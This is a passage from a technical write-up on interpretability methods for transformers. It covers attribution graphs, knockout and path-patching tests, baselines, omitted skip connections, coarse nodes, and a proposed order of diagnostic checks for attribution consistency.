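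Janzing and colleagues show that a modified Shapley Flow gives the same numbers as their own definition. The modification adds an edge from each noise input to its node and attributes uncertainty instead of a change in value. The flow through the new edge is the node's own contribution, and it joins the flow inherited from earlier nodes. Janzing and colleagues still prefer their definition because Shapley Flow's depth-first procedure is much more complicated.

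Their measure can also change when the analyst leaves out an intermediate node that adds noise, because merging that node's noise with the next node's removes some of the combinations over which the Shapley value averages. Inserting an exact copy of a node doesn't change the measure. Hidden nodes in a neural network usually add no noise after training, so leaving them out doesn't change the measure in this way.

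### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph avoids most interactions by holding parts of the model fixed. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the models' MLPs with features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature takes a token's vector at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

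For a given prompt, they also freeze the attention weights and layer normalisation denominators at the original model's values. The direct effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear. The weight of the edge between them is the source feature's activation times a fixed coefficient, which sums over all direct routes through attention heads and skip connections. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, below which the feature stays at zero.

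The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly. In the largest versions, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with features in place of MLPs and no correction, its most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of cases. For the graphs, they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which are constants with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The output then matches the original exactly on the graph's prompt, however good or bad the features are, so the match is not evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism.

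To measure influence over several steps, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. With these scaled edges in a matrix $A$, the influence over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A^2$ covers the paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. This is a composed share for a whole graph, except that it ignores signs. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ both equal $x$, and $y = u - v$. The two paths cancel, so $x$ has no effect on $y$, yet its influence score is 1, the maximum. The score is useful for deciding which parts of a graph to keep, which is how Ameisen and colleagues mainly use it. It can't be read as an input's contribution to the output.

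Since the weights of the edges into each node sum to 1, tracing influence back from the output always ends at a prompt token or at an error node, which stands for something the graph doesn't explain. In an example graph, 61% of the influence led back to tokens, compared with 37% when each feature wrote to only one layer. On one prompt, an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal.

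The kind of feature also changes the paths. For a prompt that asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, single-layer features produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Cross-layer features collapsed it into the first layer, and the average path length was 2.3 instead of 3.7. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out part of the mechanism if the original model builds up the concept layer by layer, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

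### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. This almost always confirms a single edge, because the effect is linear and the test also freezes attention, so inhibiting feature A lowers the feature B that it feeds directly. They point out that it is more informative to check whether the change in B then affects a later feature C and the model's answer as the graph predicts.

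One such test used the sum 36 + 59, for which Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results supported the separation of the two paths, but the exact digits did not always match the prediction.

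These case studies are fairly lenient tests because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features at once, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest one. They also tested the graphs more systematically.

One experiment switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores averaged 0.72. Influence summed over all paths also predicted how much removing a feature would change the output better than direct edges alone did. The correlation used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts increases and decreases.

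A more demanding experiment applied the same perturbation to the original model and its linearised replacement, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got worse with depth. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes became badly mismatched, probably because the replacement keeps the normalisation fixed. Short paths in an attribution graph are therefore more reliable than long ones, and even a short path is better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

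These experiments don't test effects that pass through attention weights, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the weights fixed in the original model too. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

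### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also cause others to compensate for it. Suppose a main component outputs $m$, a backup outputs $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m)$, and the final output is $y = m + b$. Normally $m = 1$, so $b = 0$ and $y = 1$. If the analyst sets $m$ to 0, $b$ rises to 1 and $y$ doesn't change.

The total effect of removing $m$ is therefore zero. If the analyst holds the backup at its original value of zero, as path patching does with the other heads, the output falls by 1, so the direct effect is −1. The effect through the backup is +1, which cancels the direct effect. An analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that $m$ did nothing, when it normally supplies the entire output.

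*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that disabling the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output caused other heads, which had contributed little, to start copying the name. A small drop in performance after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

Compensation is a particular problem for attribution graphs, which by default show only the features active on the prompt. In the example, the silent backup would be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive parts of the model might correct for a removal, and they offer the 0.72 correlation as a check on how often the expected effects occur. That check would miss some of the compensation because their procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed for the first few layers after each removed feature, so the MLPs in those layers cannot respond.

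### Edge scores against knockouts

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that scores every connection in a language model from a single run, and compares the scores with interventions. UNPACK holds the attention weights and MLP activations at their actual values and works backwards from the output, dividing credit for it among the components. Unlike an attribution graph, it also traces credit through each head's queries and keys to the components that determined where the head attended.

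The first test used language models from the Pythia family, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly it acted on all the later attention heads, and separately on all the later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to those heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the calculated strength and the loss in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96. In the largest model it was 0.86 for attention heads and 0.90 for MLPs, over 156 subtractions.

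These correlations are strong, but each knockout cut one component off from all later components of a given type, so the test supports a component's combined score more than the score of any one edge. Comparing ranks within a layer also doesn't show whether equal scores in different layers mean the same thing.

The path-patching study of GPT-2 small identified 26 heads that together pick out the name that appears only once in a prompt. Some detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads pass on a signal to suppress it, and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the second test, which concerned paths, Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit.

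| Known connection | Prompts and heads where UNPACK found it | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition heads to Name Mover queries | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate Token heads to S-Inhibition values | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-Inhibition values | 96% | 2 |
| Previous Token heads to Induction keys | 98% | 3 |

UNPACK also identified the type of connection correctly. The original study reported no link from the S-Inhibition heads to the keys of the Name Mover heads, and for those keys UNPACK found the S-Inhibition heads only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

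But the ranking left out the heads in the model's first layer. Components in that layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt involved the task. Chen and colleagues found this by using control prompts that removed the task. On those prompts, heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources of credit, while components in the first layer barely changed. The first layer contributes to the answer like a constant term and doesn't account for the model's choice of one name over the other. Path patching includes a comparison with a control prompt from the start, and the same comparison is therefore worth making for any attribution that uses a single run.

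### How stable the scores are

Intervention scores depend on the value that replaces the removed one. Zero, an average and a value from another prompt produce different effects, for the same reason that different baselines produce different attributions. A value from a matched prompt has the advantage of being one the model actually produced. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and others, who found that common circuit scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how the experimenter removes components.

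Scores also vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that the effect of one connection in GPT-2 small differed strongly from input to input. This variation matters especially for paths that interact, because averaging can hide the interaction. Suppose that two paths work as an AND on half of the prompts and as an OR on the other half, with a total effect of 1 on every prompt. When each path is switched off alone, the two effects sum to 2 on the AND prompts and 0 on the OR prompts. These sums average 1, which matches the total effect even though the paths interact on every prompt. The analyst should therefore compare path effects with the total on each prompt before averaging.

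## Telling a faulty split from a faulty method

A consistency gap shows that two measurements disagree, but not why. The split may be faulty because it leaves out a route through the network or merges signals that later modules treat differently. Fixing this requires different nodes. The split may also be sound, with the gap coming from a method that averages each module separately. In that case, the measurements need to be combined in a different way.

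Linear networks help separate these causes. IG composes exactly in a linear network if the split includes every path, every node is a single number, and the baselines match. If a linear example has a gap, at least one of those conditions has not been met.

### A path left out

Take a layer with two tokens, each represented by a single number. An attention head gives each token a weight of ½, and a skip connection adds the first token's own value:

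$$y_1 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$$

With input $(1, 1)$ and a zero baseline, $y_1$ rises from 0 to 2. The first token contributes 1.5 and the second 0.5, so the true shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

Suppose the analyst's graph has only one node, the head. Each token supplies half of the head's output, and the head gets all the credit for $y_1$. The composed shares are therefore 0.5 and 0.5, which is an L2 distance of 0.354 from the true shares. More integration steps would not help, because every gradient is constant.

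Adding the skip connection as a second node closes the gap. The head and the skip connection each contribute 1 to $y_1$, so each gets half of the credit, and the skip connection's half goes entirely to $z_1$:

$$\hat c_1 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75, \qquad \hat c_2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$$

The raw amounts would have revealed the omission. If the skip connection stays at its real value of 1 while the head goes from 0 to 1, $y_1$ goes from 1 to 2. The run from the head to the output explains a change of 1, while the end-to-end run explains a change of 2, but this difference disappears when both are converted to shares.

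Omitting a skip connection from the graph can break a long route. Lu and colleagues traced how the word "farmers" affected BERT's prediction of "is" or "are". Its influence travelled up through several layers by skip connections and did not pass through an attention head until the last layer. A graph made only of heads does not contain this route. Their coarser graph avoids the problem by using whole token vectors at the layer boundaries as nodes, since no connection bypasses these vectors.

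The skip connection also needs the right weight. Attention rollout always gives it half. With input $(1, 3)$ in the example, the skip connection supplies 1 of the 3 units in $y_1$, and the true share of $z_1$ is 0.5, but rollout's fixed weight makes it 0.625. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) criticises such fixed rules. Its method, GradSkip, weights the two branches for each input using their activations and gradients. In this example, gradient times activation gives the correct weights, ⅓ for the skip connection and ⅔ for the attention branch. Rollout's error here is a fault of the method, because the split already includes both paths.

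### A node that is too coarse

A split can include every path and still produce a gap. In the earlier scalarisation example, each token wrote to one coordinate of a head's output, and the next module read only the first coordinate. The composed shares were 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0 because the distance the output moved counted both coordinates.

The composed shares also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the analyst multiplies the head's second coordinate by 10 and divides the weights that read it by 10. The network still computes the same function, but the head's output now moves by $(1, 10)$. The squared distance is therefore 101, and the composed shares become 1/101 and 100/101, which moves nearly all the credit to a token with no influence on the result.

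Making each coordinate a separate node fixes both problems. The first coordinate gets all the credit for the output and passes it to $z_1$, regardless of the second coordinate's scale.

Since that takes many more attention runs, a less expensive repair is to measure the head only in the direction that the later module reads. Let $w$ be the gradient of the result with respect to the head's output $u$, and use $w \cdot u$ as the head's single number. If token $i$ changes the head's output by $\Delta u^{(i)}$, the total change is $\Delta u$ and the result changes by $\Delta y$, then

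$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta u^{(i)}}{w\cdot\Delta u}\times\frac{w\cdot\Delta u}{\Delta y} = \frac{w\cdot\Delta u^{(i)}}{\Delta y}$$

The right-hand side is exactly token $i$'s share through that head in a linear network, but only approximately so in a nonlinear one, because $w$ changes along the line. This repair needs no more attention runs than LIG, which already uses a separate run for each head and target.

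Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, loses information in a similar way. It averages the gradients over all positions in a feature map, so the map gets one weight for the whole picture. Rao and colleagues tested it on their grids with disconnected quarters, placing images of the same class in two opposite corners. Only one of the two could affect the score, but Grad-CAM credited both.

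The same test would detect the coarse head, since $z_2$ gets half the credit but cannot affect the result. It would not detect the omitted skip connection, where both tokens affect the result. Rao and colleagues call passing their test necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't show whether a method divides credit correctly among the inputs that affect the result.

### When the baseline hides the fault

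Some baselines make an omitted path impossible to detect. In the earlier layer with the skip connection and input $(1, 3)$, LIG's ITB baseline starts both tokens at the first token's value, so the first stays at 1 while the second goes from 1 to 3.

| Baseline | True shares | Shares through the head alone | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.354 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

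With the second baseline, the skip connection carries the same value throughout, so it contributes nothing to the change. The faulty split therefore passes the check even though it leaves out the skip connection.

Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in images, a black baseline likewise gives zero attribution to every black pixel, even if the model used those pixels to recognise a blackbird. They mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results from a black and a white baseline. Reporting the two baselines separately is better for a path-consistency check, because an average would mix a test that can detect the omission with one that can't.

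The agreement in the second row is genuine, since the attention head accounts for the whole change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$. But it is not evidence that the same graph would account for a change in the first token.

### The skip connection in LIG

A BERT layer has two skip connections. The one around the MLP lies inside LIG's MLP run, so that run includes its contribution. The one around attention carries the target token's vector past the heads. Suzuki and colleagues hold this vector at its real value while the heads' outputs change, and the connection is not a node in their graph. The composed attribution therefore omits what the target token contributes through this connection, while the whole-layer run includes it.

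If this omission matters, the gap should be large when the whole-layer run starts from zero, because the skip connection then carries a large change. With ITB, the target's vector stays constant, so holding the skip connection fixed is correct and the omission adds nothing to the gap. The published averages fit this pattern. They range from 0.769 to 0.777 with the zero reference and from 0.214 to 0.239 with ITB.

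The distances are also high, at 0.784 to 0.791, when the zeroRatio repair puts the target's own credit back into the ITB reference. The repair takes the target's share from a run with a zero baseline. If that is the whole-layer run, as the description suggests but doesn't state, the repaired reference gives the target exactly the same share as the zero reference, which would explain why the two sets of distances are so close.

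This reading is an inference from the equations, and Suzuki and colleagues did not test it. They warn against comparing distances across references, so the fit is only suggestive.

If omitting the skip connection is the only fault, we can calculate the fraction $\lambda$ of the credit that the skip connection would have to supply. The distance is $\lambda$ times the distance between the composed shares and a list with all the credit on the target. That second distance is at most √2 if no share is negative, so an average of 0.769 requires an average $\lambda$ of at least 0.54. If the heads spread their credit evenly over 30 tokens, $\lambda$ would be about 0.78, and it would be higher if they gave the target more.

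Such values are plausible, given how often skip connections appear on the routes that Lu and colleagues traced, but counting nodes does not measure their share of the credit. The zero baseline could also contribute in other ways. It is usually further from the real input than ITB is, which tends to increase the gap from separate averaging, and layer normalisation makes numerical integration unreliable near zero. The omission also cannot explain the 0.214, which could come from scalarisation or separate averaging, for example.

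#### A rerun that would test this

The direct test is to add the skip connection as a thirteenth node beside the twelve heads:

$$\hat c_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} p_{ijh}\,q_{hj} + \delta_{ij}\,q_{sj}$$

Here $q_{sj}$ is the skip connection's share in the target's next vector, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise. The attention runs don't change, so the analyst can reuse them. Repeating only the MLP runs for a 20-token sentence takes about 7,700 gradient calculations at 32 steps, compared with about 107,000 to repeat every run.

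For the zero reference, the skip connection should start at zero. The heads should start at their output when every token vector is zero, which is nonzero because BERT adds a bias to each value vector. Changing the heads' baseline first, and recording the distance before adding the new node, would keep the effects of the two changes separate. The MLP run would then also start close to the point where normalisation causes trouble, so it may need many more steps.

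If the omission is the main cause, adding the node should remove most of the 0.77 distance, and the target's own entry should improve the most. If the distance stays near 0.77, something else is the main cause. With ITB the skip connection's share is exactly zero, so a change in the 0.214 would indicate a programming error.

### Finding a missing path with joint flow

An analyst may not know which path is missing. Joint flow can reveal this because its sum over the nodes equals the end-to-end attribution whenever every path passes through one of them.

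In the first example, with input $(1, 1)$, the joint flow through the head is 0.5 for each token, while the end-to-end attributions are 1.5 and 0.5. The amounts match for the second token, but the first token's joint flow is short by 1, which is exactly what the skip connection carries. The shortfall therefore shows which token is missing credit and how much.

A shortfall in this test has few possible causes other than a faulty split. Joint flow has no hidden baseline and multiplies the gradients before averaging, so neither a mismatched baseline nor separate averaging can cause a shortfall. Coarse nodes don't cause one either if the program multiplies the full gradient vectors. For the head with two coordinates, joint flow gives the correct values of 1 and 0. Numerical error also cancels if both calculations use the same points on the line, because the chain rule holds at each point.

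The check is also quick to compute when the nodes lie side by side, as the heads do. At each point on the line, the program passes gradients back from the output to the nodes, then from the nodes to the inputs. The skip connection must take its value at that point, not its final value. For LIG with one choice of baselines, the check would add about 7% to the gradient calculations.

Like the consistency gap, the test can't detect a path that carries no change, or missing paths whose contributions cancel for every input.

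An intervention can measure a suspected path directly. *Beyond Importance* (2026) holds the attention and MLP blocks in a model's late layers at their outputs from an unaltered run, so a change made earlier in the model can reach the output only along the skip connections. In the linear example, raising the inputs from 0 to 1 while holding the head at 0 increases $y_1$ by 1, half of the total change of 2. In a nonlinear layer, the result also depends on how the paths interact, so it may not equal the shortfall in joint flow.

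### Repeating the check on a linear copy

RelP makes a linear copy of a layer by freezing its nonlinear parts at their values on the real text. It freezes the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation, and replaces each activation function in the MLP with a fixed multiplier. The analyst can test the split on this copy without any error from separate averaging.

The analyst then measures the composed and end-to-end attributions again on the copy. If the gap between them remains, this suggests a problem with the split or the baselines. If the gap disappears, separate averaging probably caused it in the original.

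For example, the earlier quadratic network had $h = x_1 + x_2^2$ and $y = h^2$, with end-to-end shares of 0.417 and 0.583 and composed shares of 0.5 and 0.5. At the input $(1, 1)$, $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$ times 1 and $h^2$ equals $h$ times 2. Freezing these multipliers gives a copy of the network with $y = 2(x_1 + x_2)$, for which both measurements give 0.5 and 0.5. The gap disappears, so the split was not at fault. The copy's shares are wrong for the original network, so the copy helps locate the fault but does not replace the attribution.

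Freezing the attention weights also removes an input's influence on where the heads attend. If the split omitted that route, both measurements on the frozen copy would omit it too, and they would show no gap. The joint-flow test on the original network should therefore come first.

#### A published test of this kind

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used a linear copy to locate a related fault. They checked whether gradient times input gave each module's inputs the same total relevance as its outputs, and found two kinds of module for which it did not.

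For the core of layer normalisation, they derived

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the constant added to the variance. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-12}$, only a trillionth of the relevance gets through, for the same reason that IG with a zero baseline misses almost all of the change there.

In attention heads, the total changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the tokens' vectors and their matching scores, which determine the attention weights. (This covariance is across tokens, while the one in the gap formula is across points on the integration line.) Multiplication also changes the total under other rules. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) shows that when two varying quantities multiply, its propagation rule gives each the full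 relevance of the product, which doubles the total. Addition, as in a skip connection, conserves the total, but the amounts on the two branches can become extremely large, so the method rescales both branches to limit them.

Ali and colleagues then froze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors in a sentiment classifier and a classifier of handwritten digits, and compared the total relevance at the input with each model's output. The totals matched the output much more closely than before. On the digits, the original totals had been almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues think the small remaining differences probably come from biases, but they don't report a test of that.

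They also froze each kind of module separately and tested the resulting explanations. Starting with a sentence of placeholder tokens, they restored the real words from most to least relevant and measured the average probability of the correct class. A higher average indicates a better explanation.

| Frozen parts | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
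| Normalisation divisors | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from normalisation, and freezing attention alone made the result slightly worse on the IMDB reviews. Changing one kind of module at a time is a good way to find the source of a problem. But this score, like the removal tests of G-DeepSHAP, depends only on the ranking of the words.

A conservation test would also miss the coarse head's error, because the head passes on exactly as much credit as it receives but gives half of it to the wrong token.

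### Putting the tests in order

The following order follows from the derivations and examples above. It is not an established protocol, and it needs testing on real networks.

1. Check that the raw attributions in every run sum to the change that the run explains, then double the number of steps. If the gap moves substantially, the integration isn't yet accurate enough.
2. Run the input's baseline through the network and use the resulting values as the baselines for all later nodes. Check that the run from the nodes to the output explains the same raw change as the end-to-end run. If it doesn't, something that should have moved has probably stayed fixed.
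3. Compare the total joint flow with the end-to-end attribution, input by input. Add links to the graph until they match.
4. Measure the gap again on a linear copy. If it has vanished, separate averaging is the likely cause of the gap in the original.
5. If a gap remains on the copy, divide the vector nodes into coordinates or measure them in the direction the next module reads. Once every node is a single number, every path is present and the baselines match, the copy must have no gap.
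6. Return to the original network with the repaired split. Apart from numerical error, any gap now comes from separate averaging.

The table shows what to expect when only one fault is present and the baseline lets every path carry some change.

| Fault | Doubling the steps | Total joint flow | Gap on the linear copy | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few integration steps | Gap changes | Matches | Vanishes | More steps |
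| Mismatched hidden baseline | Little change | Matches | Remains | Inheriting the baseline |
| Omitted path | Little change | Falls short or overshoots | Remains | Adding the path |
| Coarse node | Little change | Matches | Remains | Refining the node |
| Separate averaging | Little change | Matches | Vanishes | Multiplying gradients before averaging |

A mismatched baseline and a coarse node produce the same results in the first three tests, so the only way to tell them apart is to see which repair works. It makes sense to try the baseline first because it is easier to fix.

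A separate test of the attribution method is to rewrite the network without changing its function. End-to-end IG must give the same attribution before and after the rewrite. If another method's end-to-end attribution changes, as LRP's did in the rewritten VGG19, the method is at fault regardless of the split. A change in the composed attribution is harder to interpret because the rewrite may have changed the nodes. Rescaling one coordinate of a head is a useful version of the test because it changes only the units, not the graph. If the composed shares change, as they did from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.01 and 0.99 in the earlier example, the fault is in how the head was reduced to one number.

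### Faults that cancel

Real splits can have several faults at once, and a small gap doesn't rule them out. Suppose a head outputs the vector $(z_1, z_2)$, and the next module reads only $z_2$ and adds a skip connection from $z_1$. The result is $y = z_1 + z_2$, so with input $(1, 1)$ and a zero baseline, the true shares are 0.5 each.

| Nodes in the graph | Composed shares | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
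| Whole head | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole head and skip connection | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.354 |
| Separate coordinates | 0, 1 | 0.707 |
| Separate coordinates and skip connection | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The first graph has a gap of zero even though it omits the skip connection and treats the head as one node. Treating the head as one node assigns $z_1$ half of the credit for a route that $z_1$ doesn't influence, and this amount happens to equal the credit $z_1$ should get from the missing route. Fixing only one of the faults makes the gap nonzero, and fixing both returns it to zero.

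An analyst who kept only the changes that reduced the gap would therefore keep the worst graph. The joint-flow test would show that this graph is wrong, because the flow from $z_1$ through the head is 0 while the end-to-end attribution of $z_1$ is 1. The test is worth running even when the composed and end-to-end shares agree.
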